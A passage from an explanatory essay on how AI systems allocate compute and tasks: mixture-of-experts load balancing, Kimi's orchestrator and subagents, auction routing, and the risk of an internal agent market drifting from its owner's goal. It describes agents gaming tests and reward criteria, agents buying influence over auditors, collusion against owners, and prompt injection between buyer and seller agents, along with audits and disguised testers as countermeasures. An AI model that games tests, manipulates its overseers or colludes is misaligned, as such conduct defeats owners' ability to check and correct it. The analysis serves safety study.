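Without a penalty, the busiest expert handled almost 18 times the average load, and the model made much worse predictions. An early lead therefore harmed the system even without theft or false credit. The same could happen in an internal market if early winners use their wealth to buy the computing time their rivals need to improve.

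### From penalties to prices

The drawback of auxiliary losses is that they adjust the same parameters the model needs to predict text. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that the load stays uneven if the penalty is too weak, but a penalty that is too strong can dominate training at the expense of the model's main task.

Lewis and colleagues replaced the penalty with an auction. Their layer gives every expert an equal number of tokens and uses an existing auction algorithm to look for the assignment with the highest total score. In this algorithm, tokens in effect bid up the prices of crowded experts until each expert has its quota. The resulting models used computing time about as efficiently as the 2017 design.

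Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, and each of four tokens needs one of them:

| Token | Score for A | Score for B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All four tokens score higher with A. But if A's price is 0.25 higher than B's, tokens 3 and 4 switch to B, and each expert has two tokens. The total score is 2.7, the highest possible with an even split. The router doesn't have to compare every possible assignment, because at the right price, sending each token to the expert with the highest score minus price produces the best balanced result.

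Running a full auction in every layer for every batch of training text takes too long in a large model. DeepSeek, another Chinese AI company, found a cheaper way to reach similar prices, which Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, describe. Each expert has a bias, which the router adds to its score when choosing experts but ignores when weighting their outputs. After each batch, the system updates the biases:

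new bias = old bias − 0.001 if the expert received more tokens than average

new bias = old bias + 0.001 if it received fewer

In the example, A's bias falls and B's rises, so the gap between them grows by 0.002 per batch. If the same four tokens kept arriving, token 3 would switch to B after about 50 batches and token 4 after about 100. The loads would then be equal and the biases would stop changing.

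In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert's load was 72 percent above average with an auxiliary loss and 4 percent above with biases. The biases also improved perplexity slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. They adjusted too slowly when updated in steps of 0.0001, and with steps of 0.01 they fluctuated late in training, much as prices in Spawn's auctions did.

Han and Zhong showed that DeepSeek's rule is a simplified form of a standard method for solving assignment problems. In that method, each expert's bias is a dual variable, which economists call a shadow price. It measures how much the total score would change if the expert had room for one more token.

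Quantile Balancing, a newer method, calculates the biases directly rather than in small steps. For each token, it finds how large a bias an expert would need for the router to choose it. It then sets the expert's bias so that the router would choose that expert for the right fraction of tokens. In the example, this would immediately place the price difference at the boundary between tokens 2 and 4. Kimi K3 uses this method, estimating the boundary from counts collected across all the machines. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (Neitemeier, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calculate the boundary exactly with little computation. In models with 256 experts, the busiest expert's excess load over a whole training step was 74 percent with the exact calculation, compared with 92 percent when averaging separate estimates from each machine.

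The excess was much larger within the small batches that a group of machines processes together, where the busiest expert still handled more than six times the average load. A single price can't suit every batch, since one might be mostly computer code and the next mostly French. When Neitemeier and colleagues also adjusted the router according to the load in each small batch, the busiest expert's load fell to about 4.5 times the average. They tested only one model size, with one run for each method.

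Developers therefore often combine prices and penalties. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that combines biases with a slight penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. In the model's first few layers, a fixed formula assigns experts by token identity, so there is no competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination with a stronger penalty. Its developers found that routing could become unstable late in training, so they gradually reduced the bias steps to zero.

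Penalties and prices also differ in their effect on specialization. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measured how much the choice of experts depended on the subject area of the text. Stronger penalties balanced the load better but weakened this dependence. Even a strong penalty left the load less balanced and the experts less specialized than biases did.

### Prices that nobody receives

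These biases are prices only in a limited sense. In a market, a popular expert would earn money and could buy more processor time with it. Here, popularity lowers the expert's bias, and the expert earns nothing. Experts can't save, pay one another or go broke, so a parasite couldn't live on another expert's income. But an expert that is twice as useful as the rest doesn't get twice the computing time, because the rule is designed to equalize loads, mainly to keep expensive processors busy.

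The target can be something other than equal use of every expert. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if several experts share a processor, only their combined load needs to match that of other processors. The owner chooses the target to suit the hardware and uses the prices to enforce it.

Allocation can also leak information about later tokens, which a language model should not have during training, when it has to predict each token from the ones before it. In a method called Expert Choice, each expert picks its preferred tokens from a whole batch. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert picks an early token then depends on the tokens that come later. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model with nine such layers and 16 experts could leak more than 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token. The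 model could then appear to predict well by using the leaked information. DeepSeek avoids this by setting biases from previous batches, and Lewis and colleagues turned off their auction when the model was not in training.

### A lead model and its frozen subagents

When agents exchange text or run programs, no simple formula connects one agent's work to the final result, so designers face the credit-assignment problem again. In most large teams of language-model agents, they avoid it by putting one model in charge. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one "orchestrator" plans the task, creates subagents while it runs, and combines their results. The orchestrator can give each subagent a different role, model and set of tools, and many subagents can work at once.

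Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of how to train such a system. It describes an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program changes a model's behavior to increase a numerical reward. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so this stage of training changes only the orchestrator.

Moonshot's Kimi Team chose not to divide reward among the subagents because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which of them did their parts well. No subagent can therefore gain by doing nothing, as it could if the reward were split equally. But the subagents also can't learn from their mistakes, so any improvement at this stage has to come from how the orchestrator uses them.

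The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (reward for finished subtasks) + (quality of the final result)

The first part deals with "serial collapse," in which the orchestrator defaults to doing everything itself and never learns that parallel work might be better. But rewarding the use of subagents encourages the orchestrator to create useless ones, a problem the Kimi Team called "spurious parallelism." The team added the second part to discourage this, since subagents without a sensible task would presumably finish fewer subtasks. An orchestrator could still earn both extra rewards by assigning many trivial subtasks, so λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the final result.

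The extra rewards help early exploration and then disappear, which is a practical answer to Minsky's warning that rewards for intermediate steps can distort a machine's values. An internal market can't easily remove such rewards, because its agents keep paying one another for intermediate work as long as the market runs.

The Kimi Team also limited the time an orchestrator could use. They counted "critical steps," which include only the slowest subagent in each group working in parallel:

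critical steps = sum over all stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose a search requires 30 steps of work, and assigning it to subagents takes the orchestrator one step:

| Arrangement | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator does everything | 30 | 30 |
| Three subagents take 10 steps each | 31 | 11 |
| Three subagents take 20, 5 and 5 steps | 31 | 21 |
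| Three useful and seven useless subagents take 10 steps each | 101 | 11 |

This measure favors an even division of work. Extra subagents improve the score only if they shorten the slowest part; otherwise the score doesn't change. In the last row, seven useless subagents use 70 steps of computing without worsening the orchestrator's score. In a market where agents paid for processor time, someone would have to pay for those steps.

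On tasks that required wide searches, the swarm finished up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. Its accuracy score, which combines how many of the required items it found and how many of its answers were right, rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. This is good evidence that central assignment can work well. But the swarm can do far more total work in the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which system used a fixed amount of computing better.

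Agents can game rewards without a market. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test, with no market among them, seemed mainly to be seeking information about how the test was scored.

### Who decides in large deployments

Large deployed teams appear to rely on central assignment. By April 2026, a newer version of Moonshot's swarm could run up to 300 subagents at once and make more than 4,000 tool calls (requests to other programs, such as search engines) in one task, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that among the developers of the industrial systems it covers, only Moonshot publicly describes training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The survey also lists OpenAI's Codex, which runs several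 software-writing agents in parallel, but does not credit OpenAI with a published method for training them as a team.

Such teams resemble Coase's firms, which direct work internally and use prices only when they deal with outsiders. Moonshot, for example, lists Kimi K3 at $3 per million tokens of new input and $15 per million of output, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A customer whose orchestrator creates more subagents pays a larger bill, but the subagents don't need to bid or pay one another.

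As on early timesharing computers, a single owner has little need for a market, especially when the lead model can estimate from the task roughly what each part needs. The case for a market is stronger when the lead model can't predict which of several very different models can do a job most cheaply.

### Auctions in which models bid for tasks

*Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tests this case with a system called SALE. Each agent bids by writing a plan for the task. The system estimates each plan's cost and value, then provisionally chooses the agent whose plan has the lowest cost minus value. Cheaper agents may then improve their plans by consulting a memory of similar successes and failures, and the system chooses again.

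Suppose a large model offers a plan with a cost of 10 and a value of 16, for a score of −6. A small model's plan has a cost of 3 and a value of 8, for a score of −5, so the large model is ahead at first. If the small model uses the memory to raise its plan's value to 10, its score becomes −7 and it gets the task.

SALE did better than using the largest agent for everything:

| Result compared with the largest agent alone | Deep search | Coding |
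|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Work given to the largest agent | −65% | −40% |
| Total spending | −42% | −25% |

Established routers, which choose a model from the description of the task, did worse than the largest agent, saved little money, or both. As the memory grew, SALE also chose the smallest agents more often. But SALE had more information than the routers because it received each agent's plan before choosing. The plans and the memory may therefore explain much of the improvement, and a central program that used the same plans might do just as well without an auction.

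*Agora* (2026) describes an auction based on each agent's estimated chance of success:

bid = pᵞ − β × cost

Here p is the estimated chance of success, and cost combines price and delay on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of differences among high probabilities. The constant β sets the weight given to cost.

Suppose γ is 0.5, a large model has a 90 percent chance of success at a cost of 1, and a small model has a 70 percent chance at a cost of 0.1. The large model scores higher when β is 0.1 (0.85 to 0.83), but the small model scores higher when β is 0.2 (0.82 to 0.75). The system's owner thus decides how much an extra chance of success is worth, as an external funder would.

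The result also depends on how well models estimate their own chances of success. If the small model in this example wrongly reported 90 percent, it would win at either setting. Even random errors cause trouble, because an auction tends to choose the agent that most overestimates its chances. Suppose ten agents each have a 60 percent chance of success, and their estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 70 percent. The highest estimate will average about 68 percent, but the winner will succeed 60 percent of the time.

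Agora calibrates its estimates, adjusting them to match actual success rates. SALE judges plans rather than relying on a single stated probability. Neither bidding formula penalizes an agent for a failed promise, whereas in the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, a hypothesis that promised too much lost money and eventually could not win. That method needs many repeated decisions, while calibration needs a record of past successes on tasks similar enough to the new one.

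Collecting the estimates also uses computing time. Agora queries every eligible agent about every part of a task, so ten agents and 100 parts require 1,000 queries before any work begins. Its developers suggest shortening the list of candidates first, which would bring back some central selection. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes another format for choosing among models, the reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer's work, usually by offering lower prices.

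### Instructions to compete and selection by earnings

A language model can bid simply because its prompt or the surrounding program asks it to. This is different from a system in which earnings determine which agents survive or how they change:

| System | How it allocates work | What changes after success |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model | Router scores and load biases | Training improves the chosen experts and the router |
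| Moonshot's swarm | Orchestrator's decisions | Training improves the orchestrator |
| SALE | Scores for plans | The shared memory gains an example |
| Agora | Estimated success minus cost | The bidding formula keeps no balance |
| *Economy of Minds* | Bids backed by wealth | The winner's wealth may grow, and rich agents have mutated copies |

Only the last of these, Qi and colleagues' revival of Baum's Hayek machine, selects agents by their wealth, and that selection acts only on the agents' prompts.

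SALE therefore provides evidence about how well an auction can allocate work among a fixed set of models, but little about how agents would change if the system chose which ones to copy by their earnings. If an agent tries to win only because its instructions tell it to, rewriting them can remove that tendency. When agents are selected by earnings, however, a profitable habit can spread without anyone asking for it, as parasitism did in Tierra.

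### Markets that reach outside the system

Agents may also trade with agents that belong to other people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a set of linked digital markets for AI agents a "sandbox economy." It uses the term *permeability* for how much the sandbox and the human economy can affect each other. An internal market would have low permeability if its currency bought only processor time on one machine, and high permeability if its agents could spend real money or hire outside services.

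The paper argues that a fully sealed sandbox would have no value, since its results have to reach people somehow. Autonomous systems can also make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to supervise them as they trade. The paper therefore recommends safeguards set up in advance, including technical and legal ways to oversee agents and verify what they do. These are proposals, and the paper's definition of permeability does not by itself show how much outside contact is safe.

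Microsoft built a simulated marketplace to study how language models behave as buyers and sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes experiments on how well such markets serve their users when buyers and sellers have different information, and on whether agents favor offers because of their position in search results or the order in which they arrive. In other experiments, agents face attempts to manipulate them with psychological persuasion, fake credentials and *prompt injection*, which is text placed in a message to act as an instruction to the model that reads it. The researchers vary the amount of competition and the underlying models to see when each tactic works.

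An internal market would need the same tests, because if buyers tended to accept the first offer, sellers would earn more by answering quickly than by doing good work. A system that copied rich agents would then be copying fast ones.

Prompt injection also bypasses encapsulation, because a language model that buys a service has to read what the seller writes. If that text can change the buyer's decisions, the seller can take the buyer's money through what looks like a voluntary payment.

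## Whether a long-running internal market would drift from its owner's goal

An internal market may have no goal of its own that could change. Miller and Drexler expected the agents in such a market to have many different goals, and *Markets and Computation* states that the system as a whole "will typically have no goals." It proposes judging the system's intelligence as an examiner judges a person's, by how well it achieves goals that someone else sets.

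A market drifts if its owner's goal stays the same but the owner gets less and less of what they want, because resources have moved to agents that do something else. This can happen without any agent intending it. Miller and Drexler described a similar effect in government agencies, which grow when elected leaders expand their budgets. An agency that achieves its goals too cheaply may have its budget cut, so selection favors agencies that spend more than they need to, even if public-spirited people run them all.

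### Beating the payment rule or meeting the wrong criterion

Suppose an owner wants reliable software and pays 100 for each program that passes a set of tests. Type A agents spend 10 to write each reliable program, so they make a profit of 90. The owner can still waste money in two ways.

First, even when the owner pays for the right result, an agent can exploit the payment rule by collecting part of the 100 without helping to write a program that passes. Eurisko's heuristic H59 did something similar by putting its own name on other heuristics' discoveries.

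Second, the payer's criterion can be wrong even if the market satisfies it. Suppose agents of type C write programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs, and this saves them 1 per program. They make a profit of 91, and every payment is correct, because the owner offered 100 for a program that passes and received one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a real example. The US government wanted cars with low emissions, but its rules rewarded cars that passed an emissions test. Volkswagen installed software that changed how the engine ran during the test.

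Better accounting and property rights can stop agents from exploiting the payment rule. They would not stop C and might help it, because agents paid exactly according to the owner's criterion will sooner find the cheapest way to pass the tests. The owner could distinguish the two failures by checking a few programs thoroughly outside the market. If some agents grow rich while fewer programs pass the tests, those agents are probably exploiting the payment rule. If more programs pass the tests but fewer pass the thorough check, the criterion is probably flawed.

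### How a 1 percent advantage compounds

In the human economy, the money a successful business method earns goes to people, who may forget the method or fail to teach it. Miller and Drexler called this an indirect market. They thought software could support a direct market, in which a successful strategy buys itself more processing power and copies itself, so its share of the system can compound.

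In a minimal model, a lineage is an agent together with all the copies descended from it, and s is the lineage's share of the system's resources. Each lineage's resources grow in proportion to its income. If one lineage earns a fraction a more per unit of resources than all the others, its share after one round is:

s(next) = s(1 + a) / (1 + as)

The denominator keeps the shares adding up to 1. The ratio of the lineage's share to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1 + a per round, so after t rounds:

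s / (1 − s) = (1 + a)ᵗ × s(start) / (1 − s(start))

A lineage that starts with one millionth of the resources and earns 1 percent more than the others reaches half when 1.01ᵗ is about a million:

| Share of resources | Rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 930 |
| 10% | 1,170 |
| 50% | 1,390 |
| 90% | 1,610 |
| 99% | 1,850 |

For the first two thirds of the time it takes to reach half of the resources, the lineage holds less than 1 percent, and an owner who watches only totals would hardly notice it. If each round lasted a minute, as in most of Spawn's auctions, the lineage would reach 1 percent after about 15 hours and half after 23. With one round a day, it would take almost four years to reach half.

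The size of the advantage affects the number of rounds much more than the starting share does. Starting a thousand times smaller adds only about 690 rounds, while an advantage of only 0.1 percent raises the total to about 13,800. In the software example, C's profit is 91 and A's is 90, so C has an advantage of 1.1 percent and would grow from a share of one millionth to one half in about 1,250 rounds.

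The model leaves out luck, which matters while a lineage is small. If a lineage starts with one agent, and each agent's number of successors follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.01, the lineage has about a 98 percent chance of dying out. But mutation can produce the same trick again, and after 35 independent appearances there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one lineage survives.

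The model also assumes that the advantage never shrinks, which is a stronger assumption. In the reproduction of Hayek4, competition raised every surviving agent's bid until none made a profit. A dishonest advantage would shrink in the same way if rivals copied the trick, but the copying would also spread the trick faster than its inventor's lineage would alone.

The formula applies equally to good and bad lineages. A lineage that served the owner 1 percent better would spread just as quickly, as long as the owner's payments reflected the improvement.

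### Resets, copying bans and audits

An owner could change the rules to slow the lineage's growth. With the same 1 percent advantage and the same start at one millionth, the results are:

| Change to the market | What happens to the lineage |
|---|---|
| Restore all original shares every 100 rounds | It never exceeds 2.7 millionths |
| Tax all resources at 2% per round and return them in the original proportions | It settles at about 2 millionths |
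| The same tax at 0.5% | It settles at just under half |
| Ban copying, and limit each agent to ten times its original share | It stops at ten millionths after about 230 rounds |
| Audits that halve the advantage | It reaches half after about 2,770 rounds |
| Audits that end the advantage at round 1,000 | It stays at about 2% |

Resets are effective, but they erase the gains of lineages that serve the owner better, so the market stops identifying which agents are useful. A reset has to cover copies as well as money. If the owner gives every agent the same balance but leaves the copies running, a lineage that has tripled its number of agents gets three times as much money. The tax has the same drawback in a milder form, because it holds back every lineage whose advantage is below roughly the tax rate, including the useful ones.

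A ban on copying would not be enough, because a rich agent could still buy more processor time for itself, so the table pairs the ban with a limit on each agent's share. Other agents might also imitate the rich agent's method. As Hendrycks points out, natural selection requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones, not that anything reproduces. The ban would also hurt performance, since much of the accuracy of Qi and colleagues' language-model economy came from mutated copies of rich agents.

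Audits have the advantage of leaving honest lineages alone. If an audit catches the lineage in a fraction q of rounds and confiscates a fraction F of its resources each time, the lineage's average growth factor relative to the others is about:

(1 + a)(1 − qF)

A lineage with a 1 percent advantage stops growing when qF, the average share of its holdings that the owner takes per round, is also about 1 percent. The owner could catch the lineage in one round out of 100 and take everything, or in one out of ten and take a tenth. An audit that only ends the advantage does not reverse earlier gains.

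Audits also favor tricks they fail to detect. Suppose a second lineage has the same advantage as the first but uses a trick the auditors don't recognize and starts a thousand times smaller. Even if the audits stop the first lineage completely, the second reaches a half share after about 2,080 rounds.

### Why an unearned advantage might last

No general rule can recognize fraud, as Miller and Drexler conceded, so auditors can look only for tricks they know how to detect, while a market that keeps mutating its agents will continue to produce new tricks.

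A rich agent could also use its wealth to influence whoever decides the payments. It could outbid auditors for processor time, pay the agents that measure results, or buy help writing reports that persuade a human funder. Suppose that for every 1 percent of the resources a lineage holds, its advantage rises by a tenth of a percentage point, so that it earns 6 percent more than the others when it holds half. This hardly changes the early rounds, when the lineage is small and has little influence, but it cuts the time the lineage takes to grow from 1 percent to 99 percent from 920 rounds to about 300, leaving the owner a third of the time to respond.

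Hendrycks's paper is mostly about separate AIs that companies and armed forces use to compete with one another, but one part considers an AI that delegates its goal to subagents. The subgoals may not add up to the original goal, and subagents may gain by manipulating or overpowering the agents they depend on. Hendrycks compares subagents to company departments, which have an incentive to make the rest of the company depend on them and often become powerful enough to harm it.

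Another of Hendrycks's examples is gut bacteria, which help people digest food but can multiply out of control when antibiotics kill their competitors. Similarly, an agent that was useful while rivals limited its growth could become harmful without changing, once those rivals went broke. These analogies show how a conflict among subagents could arise, but not how often it would.

### Breeding and wild selection

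Hendrycks's general argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet these conditions and that selection usually favors selfishness, meaning behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An internal market that makes mutated copies of its richest agents meets all three conditions by design.

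Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that these conditions are only a minimum. Selection can also resemble the breeding of domestic animals, in which people choose traits they want, such as docility. They argue that the more that intelligent planners direct the process, the less reason there is to expect selfishness, even when companies compete ruthlessly. They too are discussing separate AIs, and they agree that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

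An internal market falls between breeding and wild selection. The owner decides what to pay for, as a breeder decides which traits to favor. But a breeder can choose not to breed a dog that bites, whereas the Hayek machine copied any agent whose wealth passed a threshold, without anyone inspecting it first. The comparison with breeding is reassuring only if the owner inspects agents before allowing copies. Boudry and Friederich also note that natural selection has less effect when improvements pass freely between lineages or when designers replace whole systems at once. An owner who regularly replaced agents with redesigned ones would interrupt the steady compounding in the model.

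*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, comes closer to the case of selection among the parts of one system. It discusses AI systems whose components and learning rules can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Such systems could evolve very quickly, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's account of the paper, because they could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. *Evolvable AI* recommends that people keep complete central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Under that rule, wealth alone could never entitle an agent in an internal market to be copied.

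Boudry responded that they had overstated how close AI was to dangerous evolution. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he accepts that natural selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and that it works as well in software as in living things. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay precautions against a serious or irreversible threat. The two sides agree that uncontrolled evolution is dangerous but disagree about how soon it might arrive.

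Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose testing for the danger directly by examining the system of agents around a model as well as the model itself. Such a test would distinguish between designs that look similar from outside, such as Qi and colleagues' economy, which selects its agents, and Moonshot's swarm, which does not.

Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution* is about competition in a future society, not inside one machine. Bostrom warned that evolution could favor beings that lack what people now value, including consciousness and enjoyment. In one scenario, minds buy more and more of their mental functions from specialized modules, until no one is left whose welfare matters. He argued that preventing such outcomes might require a single authority able to coordinate policy worldwide.

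In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi also considers how competition between separate actors can lead the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Assadi names three things that could in principle stop this: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. The owner of an internal market has something like a world government's power over it, because the owner can change the rules for every agent or switch the whole system off. This is a good reason to expect drift inside the market to be easier to control than competition among companies or countries, provided the owner notices the drift.

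### What an owner could do

The owner can start with unbreakable property rights and an external funder that pays only for final results. As Miller and Drexler noted, a market in which theft is impossible needs no police who might become corrupt. But these protections depend on correct code, as the bugs in Hayek3 showed. They also don't stop C, because C steals nothing and delivers exactly the result the funder pays for.

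Rivals can help expose C. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that a collection of highly capable AI services need not behave like one agent with one goal. A client can ask one service to propose a plan and another to criticize it, and can compare competing services. Drexler adds that services can avoid collusion if they are fixed functions, which can't negotiate or adapt to one another's purposes. Four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* concluded that this general picture fitted language models quite well. But agents in a market that copies and mutates them are not fixed. Drexler's 2019 report accepts that evolutionary pressure can turn simpler systems into powerful agents, and calls the unintended emergence of problematic behavior "a real concern."

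Rivals also restrain a lineage less effectively once it dominates. Hendrycks proposes that cooperating AIs could restrain a selfish one, but only while no single AI is stronger than all the rest combined. In the model, a lineage reaches that point when it holds half the resources.

*Markets and Computation* suggests catching sellers that behave well only during tests by having testing agents pose as ordinary customers. A seller that can't tell them apart has to do good work for everyone. A bad reputation is a weak punishment if an agent can return under a new name, so new sellers can instead post a bond, which they lose if their work proves faulty. Suppose disguised testers find faults in 5 percent of C's programs. A bond of 20 then costs C an average of 1 per program, which cancels its advantage over A, and a larger bond makes C less profitable than A. But the testers need a better standard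 than the owner's original tests, or they will approve C's programs too.

Biology offers some reason for optimism, because cells and bodies depend on cooperation among parts that could have competed. Phelps and Russell (2015), in *Economic drivers of biological complexity*, review how this is possible. One rule they cite is that cooperation through repeated exchange can evolve when:

chance of meeting again > cost of helping / benefit to the other

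If helping costs one agent 2 and is worth 10 to the other, the chance that they will interact again has to be above 20 percent for cooperation to last. An owner could encourage cooperation by having the same agents work together repeatedly. But the same condition applies when two agents help each other deceive the owner, so repeated contact would make collusion easier too.

Charging agents for computing can limit their abilities. Drexler argues that strong optimization for a narrow task removes unrelated abilities because they use resources, just as a racing car can't carry a busload of passengers. The designer can strengthen this effect by setting the price of computing above its real cost. On this view, an agent that pays for its own processor time can't afford to develop elaborate schemes unrelated to its job.

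This works only if the schemes cost more than they earn. An ability to mislead auditors that costs 1 per job and brings in 2 would spread under the same pressure. Drexler's argument also assumes that tasks are limited in time and scope and that there is a charge for unwanted side effects. A market in which agents keep their wealth between jobs does not fully meet those conditions, because an agent can profit from effects that outlast the job.

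The owner could run the market only long enough to find good agents, then stop payments and copying, and keep those agents. After 500 rounds, the lineage with a 1 percent advantage would hold only about 0.014 percent of the resources. Once stopped, the system could not adapt until the owner restarted the market, preferably with the original shares.

A capable owner's most drastic remedy is to replace the market with direct control, such as an orchestrator that assigns all the work. This is harder if the owner relied on prices to learn what each part was worth, because those prices are no longer reliable. The owner also has to act in time. At one round per minute, the lineage that buys influence would grow from 1 percent of the resources to 99 percent in about five hours, so the whole change could easily happen between weekly reviews.
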